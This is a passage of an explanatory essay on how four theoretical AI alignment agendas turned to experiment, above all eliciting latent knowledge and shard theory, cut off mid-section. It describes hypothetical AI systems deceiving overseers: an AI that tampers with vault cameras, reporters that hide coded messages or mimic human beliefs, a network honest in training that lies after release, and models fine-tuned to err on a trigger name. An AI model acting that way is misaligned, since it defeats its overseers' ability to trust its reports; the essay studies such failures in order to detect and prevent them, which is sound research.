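# How four theoretical AI alignment agendas turned to experiment, and what each gained and lost

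## Why theoretical alignment research was thought hard to staff

AI alignment is research that tries to make AI systems do what their developers intend, including systems that outperform the people who oversee them. Most alignment researchers run experiments on existing models. A smaller number work on theory, often in groups of one to five, looking for the definitions and arguments needed to decide which experiments to run. By 2022, some of these theorists were arguing that more staff would do little to speed up their work.

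The systems at issue are neural networks, which turn an input, such as a passage of text, into an output through a long series of simple arithmetic operations. The adjustable numbers in that arithmetic are called weights. GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, has about 175 billion of them. To train a network, developers choose a loss, which is a number that measures how far the network's outputs are from the desired ones. They then run the network on examples, calculate how a small change in each weight would change the loss, and shift all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers it. GPT-3's training consisted of guessing the next word of internet text trillions of times, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson explained in *My AI Safety Lecture for UT Effective Altruism* (2022). The weights stay fixed after training, while the activations, which are the numbers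 the network computes as it processes an input, vary with the input. Researchers can read every weight and activation, but the numbers aren't labeled, so they have to investigate what the network has learned.

### Conceptual and applied research

Shimi (2021), in *Alignment Research = Conceptual Alignment Research + Applied Alignment Research*, proposed dividing the field in two. Conceptual research clarifies confused ideas, such as what it would mean for an AI to deceive its developers or seek power, and looks for approaches to the problems this reveals. Applied research tests those ideas by experiment and adapts existing branches of machine learning to them. The division is between kinds of work, so one person can do both. Shimi thought the field would fail without both.

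The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research* (2025), drew a similar line based on how the work can be checked. Experiments can check some research, and formal methods such as proofs can check some more. His later essay *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* uses "conceptual research", in a broad sense, for work that neither can easily check. By this criterion, a theorem is easy to evaluate, but it is much harder to judge whether the theorem and its definitions capture something important about a trained network. A conceptual agenda is therefore alignment research whose main work is finding the right definitions, problems and arguments before anyone can specify experiments, though it may contain a good deal of mathematics. An experimental programme grows out of such an agenda when the work becomes runs, measurements or benchmarks that many people can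 divide among themselves.

Four agendas began on the conceptual side and later turned to experiment:

- Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), which Paul Christiano and his colleagues at the Alignment Research Center set out in 2021, is the problem of training an AI to report what it knows, even where humans cannot check the answer.
- Shard theory, which Alex Turner and Quintin Pope developed from 2022, describes an agent's values as a collection of "shards", learned influences on its decisions that past reinforcement formed and that particular contexts trigger.
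- Singular learning theory, a body of mathematics that Sumio Watanabe founded and that Daniel Murfet and others brought to alignment, relates what a network learns to the shape of the loss around its weights.
- Natural latents, the work of John Wentworth and David Lorell, are variables that make the parts of a system independent of one another and that an observer can recover even with any one part missing.

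Shimi argued that applied alignment research attracted more people than conceptual research because it was part of machine learning, produced experiments, and used skills such as programming that universities teach. In 2014 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose work was conceptual, made up almost the whole field, but by 2021 applied research had far more people, publications and prestige. Conceptual research relied on the few newcomers who had spent long enough reading the Alignment Forum, the website where much of this work appears, to find their own way in. Shimi quoted a colleague, Ryan Carey, who wanted alignment researchers to publish in mainstream machine learning venues but conceded that papers like *Logical Inductors*, a piece of MIRI mathematics, were very hard to place there. Shimi gave no headcounts and was writing as an advocate for the conceptual side.

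### Serial and parallel work

Nate Soares, who then led MIRI, gave a reason to doubt that better courses and friendlier journals would be enough to end the shortage of researchers. In *A note about differential technological development* (2022), he distinguished parallel work, which many people can do at once, from serial work, in which each insight depends on the one before. In his toy model, aligning an artificial general intelligence (AGI, a system that can do roughly any intellectual work a person can) takes 1,000 person-years of research. Of these, 900 divide into five-year pieces, which 180 people could finish in five years. The other 100 form four pieces that take 25 years each, however many people work on them.

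With these numbers, four researchers on the serial pieces and 36 on everything else would finish the whole job in 25 years. Adding more competent researchers, even a thousand, would save no time. Soares was arguing against colleagues who defended work on more capable AI by citing its side benefits for alignment. If AGI is 26 years off, research that brings it two years closer is fatal because it leaves too little time for the serial work, even if it also completes all 900 person-years of the parallel work. The limit on useful hiring follows from the same arithmetic.

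Soares used the history of mathematics and physics to explain why some research might take 25 consecutive years. He argued that fields often grow up around slightly wrong concepts, and that the people who replace those concepts tend to come from a later generation, trained on the old framework and young enough to look for another. His examples were Einstein's general relativity and Alexander Grothendieck's rebuilding of algebraic geometry. He thought each had needed someone to withdraw for years and rework the foundations. If alignment needs three such rounds, five years will not be enough, however much funding there is. As a rule of thumb, he expected work close to the observed behaviour of existing systems to be parallel, and work that depends on having the right theoretical framework to be serial. He thought much of the field's output lay somewhere between.

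Soares made clear that the model's figures are invented, and the historical cases are a selection. One reader commented under his post that all the cases came from mathematics or theory, and that engineering had sped up dramatically in wartime when governments put more people on it. Another participant replied that the choice of examples was deliberate. Nobody yet knew how to align an AGI even in principle, the participant argued, so there was no well-specified engineering problem to give people. Once someone supplied the framework, a great many engineers could work in parallel on implementation and small improvements. The exchange suggests a way to check the claim about temperament and history. An agenda should begin to absorb people once it has found its framework, so one that still cannot absorb them has perhaps not found it.

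Two complications came up in the same thread. Experimental fields also involve serial work, such as first working out how to interpret a new type of network. And researchers may need the results of parallel work to learn which problems are serial, so diverting resources from parallel to serial work is risky.

The amount of serial work may also depend on the available tools. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* treats a field's usable research as limited by whichever is smaller, the effort available or the capacity to divide that effort, coordinate it and combine the results. In its example, engineers improve a robot factory over several rounds of building and testing. Adding engineers cannot remove the time those rounds take, but an accurate simulator of the production line could, because it would let them test many changes at once. Theoretical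 alignment work had no obvious counterpart to the simulator. The forum question *How to parallelize inherently serial theory work* took Soares's diagnosis as given and asked readers to suggest techniques.

### Feedback from experiments

Extra years help a theorist only if he can find out when he has gone wrong. Aaronson said that, in his experience, progress in any science needs either experiments or, failing that, a rigorous mathematical theory. His own field, quantum computing, relied on mathematics for decades, since researchers could prove theorems about machines that nobody had yet built at scale. Alignment had seemed to him to have neither experiments nor such a theory, and he had stayed away because people in such a field risk working on whatever its leaders call important. He changed his mind when systems like GPT-3 arrived, because researchers could test safety measures on them.

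This is the strongest reply to Soares because it concerns the quality of the serial years rather than their number. A researcher who retreats for a decade with a mistaken concept loses that decade if nothing exposes the mistake. Mathematics removes only part of this risk. Singular learning theory and natural latents both rest on theorems, but a proof can show that a conclusion follows from its assumptions without showing that real networks satisfy them.

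Christiano, a theorist himself, took a middle position. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), his answer to MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky, he accepted that developers might get only one attempt at aligning a system powerful enough to be catastrophic, but argued that researchers could learn from trial and error beforehand. They already had toy models of alignment failures to work on, and standards for interpretability (the study of what goes on inside networks) that they could not yet meet. He also conceded that companies can build valuable products without solving alignment, so commercial failure will not force them to solve it, and that answers to some of the highest-level questions will have to rest on careful reasoning to an unusual degree.

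Wentworth and Lorell defend doing theory before experiments on AI. *The Plan − 2025 Update* (2025), the latest of Wentworth's yearly accounts of their work, argues that trial and error in engineering works well mostly in areas whose theoretical foundations are already solid, because the theory narrows what engineers have to try. Wentworth and Lorell also deny that putting theory first leaves them without feedback, since they can check their mathematics against ordinary physical systems such as a gas in a box. Such systems are some distance from the mathematics' intended use, so these checks don't show whether it can cross the theory–practice gap, the work between a correct theorem and a method that succeeds on real trained networks. By the time of the update, Wentworth and Lorell had tried to cross that gap with an image editor.

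### Who was hiring whom in 2024

In the winter and spring of 2024, yams, Jones and colleagues interviewed 31 senior researchers, organisation leaders, funders and others for MATS, a programme that trains new alignment researchers under experienced mentors. The interviews made it clearer how these arguments looked from the hiring side. The team sorted researchers into three types, but warned that few people fit purely into one.

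Connectors are conceptual thinkers who link theory to experiment and choose experiments based on their own models of the problem. The survey's examples of connectors included Christiano and Turner, the originators of two of the four agendas. Iterators are strong experimentalists who run many studies quickly and use each result to choose the next study. Amplifiers know the research well enough to be useful in it, but contribute most as managers and communicators who make other people more productive.

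Safety teams at the large AI companies most wanted iterators, because they had a long backlog of experiments and of questions that nobody had yet turned into experiments. Organisations with fewer than ten full-time staff also put iterators first, while those with ten to thirty ranked amplifiers above iterators. Hardly anyone was looking for connectors, except for the occasional person with a record of influential ideas. According to a comment by one author, many interviewees asked for about fifty iterators, ten amplifiers to look after them and only one or two connectors.

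A theory group fits badly into this market. Iterators are valuable where there are many experiments to run and each returns a clear result, and a group still looking for its definitions has no such experiments. More connectors may not help either, because yams and colleagues found that most small organisations exist to pursue the vision of one connector, who needs help with it and has little use for someone else's. Connectors are also slow to train and hard to recognise. A capable outsider could become a useful iterator after about six months of study, whereas the interviewees mostly thought it took weeks of conversation with several experts to identify a promising connector, and the skill came only from long practice in reasoning about AI safety. The survey concentrated on work with a strong experimental basis, so it has little direct evidence on purely theoretical groups, but yams and colleagues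 believed there were few openings for other kinds of work.

These findings described one year's vacancies. A reader objected that asking existing organisations how many connectors they need is like asking a company how many chief executives it wants. The objection is fair, since connectors often start organisations and a founder's job never appears as a vacancy. MATS replied that it had deliberately said little about the needs of new organisations. When it repeated the exercise with 23 interviews at the end of 2025, organisations still favoured iterators, but most of the technical ones expected connectors to become more valuable within two years as AI took over more of the routine experimental work. By 2026 the founders of Resolution, a new nonprofit, were arguing for a large organisation devoted to theory.

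### What to ask of each agenda

When a conceptual agenda starts producing experiments, it can look like a success to everyone involved because there are results to publish and jobs to fill. Four questions help determine what has happened to the theory.

A theory can inspire an experiment whose outcome has no bearing on whether the theory is true. To be tested, the theory has to predict something that its rivals do not, and its supporters have to be ready to give up a claim if the prediction fails. Researchers also learn little from a failed experiment if they can blame a crude method as easily as a wrong theory.

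A theory may lead to a useful technique that would have existed or worked without it. Other people with no interest in the theory may reach the same technique at about the same time, or the technique may work for reasons that aren't part of the theory. In both cases the theory deserves some credit as a source of ideas, but the technique's success is only weak evidence that the theory is true.

Soares's critics and defenders agreed that many people can divide up engineering work once the problem is clear. Signs that newcomers can take on separate pieces include groups that publish without the founders' help, shared software, and benchmarks on which a stranger can try to improve the results. A rising headcount is weaker evidence, since people may have joined because the work changed into something easier.

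Christiano agreed with Yudkowsky that researchers tend to drift towards whatever is most tractable, without being too particular about which problem it helps to solve. An agenda that becomes easy to divide is exposed to this drift. Work on ELK, for example, could produce many papers on reading facts out of networks in cases where humans already know the answer, without addressing the cases where they do not.

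## From eliciting latent knowledge to heuristic arguments, 2021–2024

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a small nonprofit that Paul Christiano founded, published *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) in December 2021. The paper explains the problem, known as ELK, through a toy example, a high-security building called the SmartVault that holds a diamond.

### The diamond in the vault

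The owner can watch the diamond through a camera but cannot operate the vault's many locks and motors, so an AI system operates them. One part of the system, the predictor, takes the footage so far and a proposed sequence of actions and predicts the footage that would follow. The system searches through many sequences and carries out one whose predicted footage people would rate as good.

Some action sequences get a good rating even though the diamond is lost. They might let a thief replace it with a fake, or tamper with the camera so that it keeps showing the diamond after it has gone. Extra cameras help only until the search finds a plan that fools all of them. Yet to predict the footage correctly, the predictor had to account for the tampering. Christiano and colleagues say that it "knows" about the tampering in the sense that some feature of its computation tracks the tampering and its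 predictions are correct because of that feature. They offer this as a working criterion and don't claim to have a formal definition of knowledge. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl and colleagues, 2026) later stated ELK formally with causal influence diagrams, which are graphs of how decisions and hidden facts affect one another. Any impossibility result it gives applies only under its formal conditions.

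The obvious remedy is to attach a second output, called a reporter, to the predictor. The reporter would use the predictor's internal computation to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still on its pedestal. Developers would train it on easy cases, such as footage of a weak AI whose attempts at tampering anyone could spot, and hope that it also answers honestly in cases that people can't judge.

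Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that this training could produce. To make the difference exact, they suppose that the predictor and the human each reason with a Bayes net, a network of variables with arrows showing which depend on which. The predictor's net might have a variable for what occupies each point in space, while the human's has a single variable for where the diamond is. The first reporter, the direct translator, converts the predictor's variables into the human's. It searches the points in space, finds the diamond in the robber's bag, and answers that the diamond has gone. The second, the human simulator, uses only the predicted footage and the actions to work out what a person who saw them would believe, and gives that as its answer.

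On the easy cases the two reporters give identical answers, so they have identical loss and the training data provides no reason to prefer either. More data of the same kind doesn't help, because people write the labels and the human simulator reproduces whatever people would write. If the labellers ever make a mistake, training favours the simulator, which copies the mistake. The two reporters give different answers only when the vault's AI does something that people can't detect, and nobody can reliably label those cases.

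### One round against the worst case

ARC approached the problem as a game with two roles. A builder proposes a way of training the reporter. A breaker then describes a situation in which the method would produce a bad reporter, and the builder may argue that the situation is contradictory or that training would still find the good reporter. If the situation is possible, however unlikely, and the method fails in it, the builder has to propose another method.

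In one round, the builder suggests having a trusted person operate the vault and try to fool other people who are watching. The operator, who knows what really happened, then supplies the labels. Suppose the camera software has a hundred weaknesses that a person could think of. The operator exploits number 9. An observer checks numbers 12, 17 and 90, finds nothing wrong, and concludes that the diamond is safe. A reporter that imitates the observer gets this example wrong and the direct translator gets it right, so the new data distinguishes them.

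The breaker replies with a better simulator, one that works like an observer patient enough to check all hundred weaknesses. In training, it fails only when the predictor has missed the operator's trick, and the direct translator fails in those cases too. Later, the vault's AI finds a way to corrupt the camera's memory under conditions that look harmless, using a fact about transistors that no human knows. No human concept corresponds to this attack, so the simulator reports that the diamond is safe. The builder has no good reason to call this situation impossible, so the breaker wins the round.

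The builder could next use AI assistants to teach people about transistors. The breaker can answer that training a network to predict something may take far less computation than training one to explain it. For instance, predicting how a protein folds might take much less than explaining why it folds that way. Christiano and colleagues want a method that needs only slightly more computation than training the unsafe system, since otherwise developers under competitive pressure might not use it. Within that limit, the predictor could still have information that people and their assistants lack.

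Other proposals would identify the simulator by its internal workings. The simulator must contain a whole model of human reasoning, whereas the translator needs only a kind of dictionary, so perhaps training should penalise complexity. The breaker responds by making the predictor enormous. The dictionary grows with the predictor and can then outgrow the model of human reasoning, which stays the same size. The builder might also compare the reporter's answers across many inputs and penalise inconsistencies, but a bad reporter could learn to give answers that look consistent to the people checking. Christiano and colleagues called their argument for this last counterexample "very far from watertight".

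The game gives theorists some of the feedback that Aaronson found missing in alignment. ARC could reject several training methods on paper in the time it would take to implement one. However, a counterexample shows only that a method isn't guaranteed to work, and ARC acknowledged that the situations its counterexamples described might never arise in practice. Its researchers still wanted a guarantee because they feared that methods tested on weak systems would fail abruptly on stronger ones. Christiano put the chance that a worst-case solution exists at perhaps 50 percent, and the chance of major progress within a year at 25 percent.

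### 197 proposals

ARC thought many people could contribute to ELK, since it had explored only a small fraction of the possible training methods. It ran a contest in early 2022, which makes ELK an unusually direct test of whether newcomers can contribute to a conceptual agenda.

Entrants could win a prize in the Alignment Research Center's (ARC) contest without solving the problem. Under the rules in *Prizes for ELK proposals*, an entry won $5,000 if it survived every counterexample ARC had published so far and forced the breaker to invent a new one. ARC offered up to $50,000 for an idea it hadn't considered that either looked promising enough or took a new idea to break. It also warned entrants that better data alone would probably not work, and that the training would have to depend on the network's internal structure.

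The Alignment Research Center (ARC) first judged the entries that arrived before 14 January. Its *ELK First Round Contest Winners* reports 30 proposals from 25 people, with $70,000 going to eight winners. ARC had received 197 proposals by the February deadline. Its *ELK prize results* lists 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000 each, totalling $274,000, but nobody received the $50,000 prize.

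The most popular idea was to reward a reporter whose answers helped another AI with some task, such as guessing the predictor's activations. ARC credited sixteen people or teams with versions of it. An honest account of the vault should help more with such a task than a simulation of human beliefs. ARC's counterexample was that a reporter can hide a code in its answers. The crudest code uses the choice of wording and is easy to prevent. A subtler one uses facts that the observations leave open, such as events on the far side of the moon. The reporter can make up these details, and the other AI can learn to decode them. The observations also leave open whether tampering has occurred, so the reporter could be rewarded for choosing that answer, too, for its usefulness as a signal.

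Sam Marks, who won $20,000 in the first round, proposed requiring answers to vary continuously with the predictor's activations. Suppose a robber raises a screen showing a picture of the diamond in front of the camera, and does it faster on each attempt. At some speed the screen goes up between two frames and the human simulator's answer flips, although the theft has hardly changed. The direct translator's answers would stay nearly the same. ARC replied that a small change in the predictor's activations need not correspond to a small change in the world. For instance, if the predictor stores its beliefs as sentences, the small edit of inserting "not" reverses the meaning.

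Several other families of proposals met the same fate:

| Proposal | Why it might favour the direct translator | ARC's counterexample |
|---|---|---|
| Limit how many of the predictor's activations the reporter may read | The simulator needs the predicted footage, while the translator can read earlier steps | The predictor may settle what people will believe before it settles what is true |
| Train a series of reporters for gradually stronger predictors | A small update should be enough to keep an honest reporter honest | A predictor may add an entirely new way of modelling the world, for which simulation is the simpler addition |
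| Change the predictor's internal state to alter one answer, then check the other answers | Only a faithful translation should give sensible consequences | The reporter can look for signs of interference at one fixed spot and make up a plausible story when it finds them |
| Compress the predictor's state so that it answers questions without revealing the footage | Honest answers should survive the compression | An ideal compression would itself simulate human beliefs and discard everything else |

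None of the entries solved ELK. ARC found some new perspectives, tricks and counterexamples in them, and their number and quality surprised its researchers. Most entries explored approaches ARC had already considered, and ARC admitted it had underestimated how much the proposals would converge.

People could evidently learn to write proposals quickly. Holden Karnofsky, whose proposals would have earned $15,000 if he had not been on ARC's board, had never written machine learning code and put his total time at 20 to 30 hours. He is an unusually favorable example, though, because he had helped with the report and was especially thanked in it. And if sixteen entrants arrive at the same idea, they have mostly duplicated one another's work. ARC's staff also still had to break the proposals themselves. They relied on many fuzzy judgements and conceded that their standards had shifted between the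 two halves of the contest. In Soares's terms, people could propose ideas in parallel, but each new round still had to wait for a few people to explain what had gone wrong in the last one.

### Asking whether the reason is the normal one

In late 2022, ARC described a different approach in *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, which set aside the search for a translator. Suppose the developers have a set of cases in which the diamond appears safe and really is. They look in the predictor's weights for an explanation of why it keeps outputting footage of a diamond. The footage has a very specific pattern, with millions of pixels, several camera angles that agree, and an object that stays the same over time. The explanation might be that the predictor simulates light reflecting off a stable arrangement of atoms.

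Now suppose a robber swaps the diamond for a perfect-looking fake between two frames. The predicted footage doesn't change, but the explanation no longer fits because the arrangement of atoms did not stay stable, so the system could flag this case as an anomaly. Unlike ordinary anomaly detection, which looks for unusual inputs, mechanistic anomaly detection looks for inputs that the network handles in an unusual way, even if they look normal. This method may also catch a network that gives honest answers in training because honesty serves some other goal, and then lies after release.

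The approach has a less ambitious goal than ELK. Developers can learn from a warning that something is different, but not where the diamond is, and the method requires a set of cases known to be free of tampering. The advantage is that developers no longer need to translate the predictor's concepts into human ones, which was where every earlier proposal had failed.

They do need to know what counts as an explanation. A proof would count, but nobody expects to prove that diamonds stay put inside a network as complicated as a physical simulation. ARC wanted a weaker standard that still relied on the network's structure. It considered causal scrubbing, a method from the research group Redwood Research, and spent much of 2022 developing its own, which it called heuristic arguments. By then about a third of its research was on defining them and another third on using them to detect anomalies.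 It also had to find explanations for real networks, and thought there was a good chance that this would be impossible. A later overview, *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, describes the work on anomaly detection as mostly on hold.

### Twin primes near one million

*Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) starts from a kind of reasoning that mathematicians use all the time but have no formal account of. To estimate the chance that two things are both true, when they know nothing about how the two are related, they multiply the separate chances. They revise the estimate if someone later points out a connection. ARC called the problem of formalising this reasoning "currently central" to its approach to ELK.

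Their main example is twin primes, pairs of primes that differ by two, such as 11 and 13. The prime number theorem gives the density of primes near a large number N as about 1/ln N, where ln is the natural logarithm. Near one million, ln N is about 13.8, so a number has about a 0.072 chance of being prime. Presuming independence, the chance that x and x + 2 are both prime is 0.072 squared, or about 0.0052, which is about 52 pairs in every 10,000 numbers.

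But whether x is prime affects the chance that x + 2 is prime. If x is a prime near one million, it is odd, so x + 2 is also odd and twice as likely to be prime as a number picked at random. That raises the estimate to 0.0105. Divisibility by 3 then lowers it. If the two numbers were independent, the chance that neither is a multiple of 3 would be 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/9. But x and x + 2 can never both be multiples of 3. Each is a multiple of 3 in a different third of cases, so the chance that neither is one is 1/3. Replacing 4/9 with 1/3 multiplies the estimate by 3/4, which gives 0.0079.

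By the same reasoning, each larger prime p multiplies the estimate by (1 − 2/p) / (1 − 1/p)². This factor is 15/16 for 5 and 35/36 for 7, and it approaches 1 as p grows. All the corrections, including the doubling, multiply the original estimate by about 1.32, giving a final estimate of 0.0069.

This estimate comes from reasons why the answer should have a certain value, without counting any twin primes. It appears to agree with actual counts, although mathematicians expect a proof to be extremely difficult. Christiano and colleagues distinguish two ways in which it could be wrong. A particular stretch of numbers could contain more or fewer pairs by chance. More seriously, someone could notice a connection that overturns the argument. For example, the first step would also give 0.0052 for pairs of the form x and x + 1, but one of two consecutive numbers is always even, so the only such pair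 is 2 and 3.

Valid arguments can also make an estimate worse for a while. In the calculation above, correcting for evenness alone moved the estimate from 0.0052 to 0.0105, further from 0.0069 than before. Christiano and colleagues prove the general point with a simpler case and conclude that no estimator will improve with every argument it receives. Someone who chooses arguments to mislead an estimator can usually succeed. This matters for the intended use because a network that hides its reasons is close to being such an adversary.

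### An estimator nobody has found

The paper's central proposal is a program called a heuristic estimator, which takes a quantity and any number of arguments about it and always returns a best guess. A proof checker, by contrast, establishes nothing about a statement until it is given a valid proof. The estimator needs to accept several arguments at once because any one of them may undermine another.

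Christiano and colleagues list six properties that a heuristic estimator should have. Its estimate of a constant should be that constant, and its estimate of a sum should be the sum of its estimates of the terms. If it is given a proof that a quantity is not negative, its estimate of that quantity should not be negative. Irrelevant arguments should not change its estimates, and neither should repeating or reordering the relevant ones. If there is no reason to think two quantities are related, its estimate of their product should be the product of its estimates of each.

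The authors knew of no estimator that satisfies the whole list, though it sounds modest. They show how easily a plausible candidate fails, using an estimator that returns the midpoint between the highest and lowest values anyone has proved possible. Let A and B be two unknown quantities, each equal to 0 or 1, about which nobody can prove anything more. Exactly one of the four possible combinations holds, so their probabilities should add up to 1. The estimator gives each combination a probability of one half, so they add up to 2.

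The paper proposes working on Boolean circuits, which are simpler than number theory and combine true-or-false inputs through gates such as AND and OR. The task is to estimate how often a circuit outputs "true" on random inputs. In one small example, two intermediate gates each have an estimated probability of 3/8, and the circuit outputs "true" when exactly one of them does. Treating the gates as independent gives 30/64, or about 0.47, but they share an input, and the correct answer is 0.25. The paper describes an estimator that tracks such correlations, but it often returns "probabilities" below 0 or above 1.

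By the end of 2022, the ELK agenda had led first to more mathematics. The new open problems concerned primes and circuits, and could be studied without training a network. They were better specified than the original problem, which had depended on agreement about what a network "really knew". There were plans for a public list of examples and a private test set, so that outsiders could submit estimators and find out how well they performed. But an outsider who found an excellent estimator for circuits would still be several unsolved steps away from getting a network to report whether the diamond was in the vault.

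*Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) adds to the definition a requirement that an estimator cannot predict its own errors. If it can predict that an argument will raise its estimate on average, it should have raised the estimate already. The paper also states a "no-coincidence principle", which holds that every mathematical expression has a heuristic argument that adequately explains it. ARC's programme depends on something like this being true, because if a network's behaviour had no explanation, the method would have nothing to compare new cases against.

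### Counting surprise

In 2024 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) proposed a way to measure how good an explanation is. Its *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* presents the agenda as a combination of mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out the algorithms inside a network and usually describes them in ordinary language, and formal verification, which proves that a system meets a specification. ARC wanted to verify networks with mathematical explanations that fell short of proof. It had supported work by Jason Gross, Rajashree Agrawal, Lawrence Chan and others, who used an understanding of small networks to prove bounds on the networks' performance, but it doubted that such proofs would scale to large networks. Gabriel Wu, who was visiting ARC, wrote a heuristic explanation of one of the same small networks for comparison.

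Surprise accounting adds the surprise in an explanation itself to the surprise that remains in the network's behaviour once someone accepts the explanation. Both are measured in bits. An event with a probability of one half carries one bit of surprise, and one with a probability of one quarter carries two. A vague explanation adds few bits but leaves much of the behaviour unexplained, while a list of every output explains everything but takes an enormous number of bits.

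ARC's worked example is a small circuit that outputs "true" on all 256 possible inputs. Treating each output as a coin toss gives a total surprise of 256 bits. Explaining the outputs in terms of the circuit's gates reduces the total to 23 bits. For neural networks, ARC hoped that the explanation with the lowest total surprise, found from ordinary behaviour, would also indicate how likely a disastrous output is, even if none has appeared in testing.

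The totals in surprise accounting depend on a choice that ARC could not justify. ARC counted one bit for learning that a gate was an OR because it assumed that every gate is equally likely to be an OR or an AND. A different range of possible gates would change the totals and might change the ranking of the explanations. ARC acknowledged that this problem remained unresolved. Its researchers could therefore use surprise accounting to compare explanations of the same circuit, but outsiders could not yet compete on the score without first agreeing to ARC's assumptions.

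### Experiments by other groups

Meanwhile, other researchers had taken up ELK's name and motivation and begun experimenting directly on language models. In 2022 Collin Burns and colleagues introduced contrast-consistent search, a method for finding a model's knowledge. They record the model's activations on a yes-or-no question, once with "yes" as the answer and once with "no". They then train a probe, a small classifier that reads the activations, to give the two versions probabilities that add up to one while avoiding a 50–50 split. The training uses no human answers, so the probe has no human judgements to copy.

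That appears to remove the main advantage of the human simulator, but consistency is a weak requirement. An average person's beliefs also give "yes" and "no" opposite values, as do a fictional character's. A probe that found either would satisfy the training condition. Christiano and colleagues had made the same objection to consistency checks a year earlier. They suspected that a false but consistent set of answers always exists, since otherwise the checks alone would be enough to establish the truth.

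EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, built on the method. Its project page, *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, justifies the work on the grounds that asking a language model is an unreliable way to find out what information it contains. Language models learn to continue human text, and people often write false things, so the most likely continuation isn't always true.

The group then created twelve datasets and fine-tuned models to make systematic errors when, and only when, the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt (Mallen, Brumley and colleagues, 2023, *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from “Quirky” Language Models*). The researchers knew both the correct answer and the error each model had learned to make, so they could tell which one a probe had picked up. Simple linear probes, especially on the middle layers of the network, usually recovered the correct answer even while the model was giving the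 wrong one. Contrast-consistent search had been attractive because it needed no labels, but the most successful probe in this comparison used a form of logistic regression, a standard statistical method that learns from labelled examples.

Researchers also used quirky models to test anomaly detection. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston and colleagues (2025) found detectors that worked well on some tasks, but none that worked across all the models and tasks.

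Unlike the theoretical work, these studies let anyone with a modest amount of computing power download a model, train a new probe and compare the result with earlier ones. They also test whether a network's activations can contain the right answer when its output is wrong, which matters for ELK. But the researchers had to know the right answers to score the probes, so the experiments do not cover questions that people cannot check. The researchers also chose the rule behind the "Bob" error, whereas the human simulator's errors come from the limits of human understanding. And when a linear probe succeeds, the network has already stored the answer in a form close to the human concept, while ARC's hardest cases were those in which no such simple correspondence exists.

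ARC had anticipated this in 2022, when it suggested toy versions of ELK for experimenters, including a small grid world with a robber, a diamond and two cameras. It expected them to be easy, because there was little reason for training to produce the human simulator in such simple settings, and an ordinary classifier would probably solve them. It was more interested in whether anyone could solve them by detecting a change of mechanism, because it thought that approach was more likely to work in harder cases.

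## From shard theory to the first steering vectors, 2022–2023

Researchers began experiments on shard theory within a year of its first essays. The theory is about what a network ends up valuing when it is trained by reinforcement learning. In this kind of training, the network, usually called an agent, takes actions and receives a numerical reward when it does well. After each reward, the training algorithm changes the network's weights to make the agent more likely to act the same way in similar situations.

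### What reward strengthens

*Shard Theory*, a series of essays that Pope, Turner and colleagues began publishing on the Alignment Forum in July 2022, argued that reward shapes an agent's values without necessarily becoming one of them. In one of Turner's examples, a developer presses a button to reward an agent each time it puts trash in a can. The reward strengthens the computations that had just led the agent to recognise trash, move towards it and pick it up. Even if the agent later learns that the button causes the reward, it has little reason to seize the button, because no computation aimed at the button was active when earlier rewards arrived. Turner thought a sufficiently reflective agent might even avoid pressing it, since that would strengthen button-pressing at the expense of clearing up trash.

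Pope and Turner meant the account to cover people too. The Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), where Turner was a postdoctoral researcher, summarized it in *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), using the example of a person who sees a friend smile. The smile triggers reward in the brain, which strengthens the thoughts that led to it, such as deciding to visit the friend or tell a joke. After many such events, the person has a "friendship shard" that becomes active in similar situations. A person or an agent has many shards, which can push toward different actions.

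The essays opposed the assumption that a reinforcement-learning agent tries to maximise its reward, which Turner admitted he had believed while writing a PhD on the subject. One argument for the assumption is that training selects agents that collect a lot of reward, but Turner answered that it selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If the goal in every training level is the only red object, selecting for reward also selects for reaching red objects. Another argument cites theorems that certain algorithms eventually find the policy, or rule for choosing actions, that earns the most reward. But these theorems hold only if the agent explores far more thoroughly than any real agent would; a person, for example, may never try a drug despite knowing it would be intensely rewarding.

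If Turner was right, alignment researchers were wasting their effort looking for a reward function that would be safe to maximise, and should instead have been working out which rewards build which values. He limited his argument to policy-gradient methods, which adjust the probabilities of actions directly, and he expected some agents to value reward weakly, as some people do. Other researchers replied that he had overstated both the claim and the number of people who disagreed with it. In 2025 he conceded that he had overlooked one route to reward-seeking. A language model may pick up thoughts about reward from the text it is first trained on, and reinforcement learning could then strengthen them.

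David Udell's overview, also called *Shard Theory* (2022), presents the theory as a research programme for explaining how an agent's history of reinforcement determines its values. Udell wrote it as a trainee under John Wentworth, one of the two researchers behind natural latents. Turner conceded that "theory" may have been the wrong word, because shard theory did not yet make precise predictions. Informally, it predicted that an agent would behave competently in several different ways on unfamiliar problems, depending on the context. It also suggested that researchers would find separable parts of the network corresponding to different values. Alternatively, the network might work as one big circuit, in which each reward slightly changed the probability of every action and nobody could pick out distinct shards.

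### A mouse trained in one corner

Turner tested these ideas with a small team at MATS, the training programme that later ran the hiring survey. Two team members, Ulisse Mini and Peli Grietzer, were his trainees. *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network* (Turner, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, March 2023) reported the first results. A second publication with the same title (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, October 2023) added more measurements.

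The team studied one of fifteen networks that Lauro Langosco and colleagues had trained to guide a mouse through mazes. Their study was about goal misgeneralisation, in which a trained system competently pursues a goal its developers did not intend. At each step the network receives a picture of the whole maze and either moves the mouse in one of four directions or keeps it still. The mouse starts in the bottom-left corner. When it reaches a piece of cheese, it earns a reward of 10 and the maze ends.

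The fifteen networks differed in where the cheese could appear during training. Turner's team chose one whose training mazes always had the cheese somewhere in the five-by-five region at the top right. That network had 3.5 million weights and reached the cheese in nearly every training maze. The team then gave it mazes where the cheese could be anywhere.

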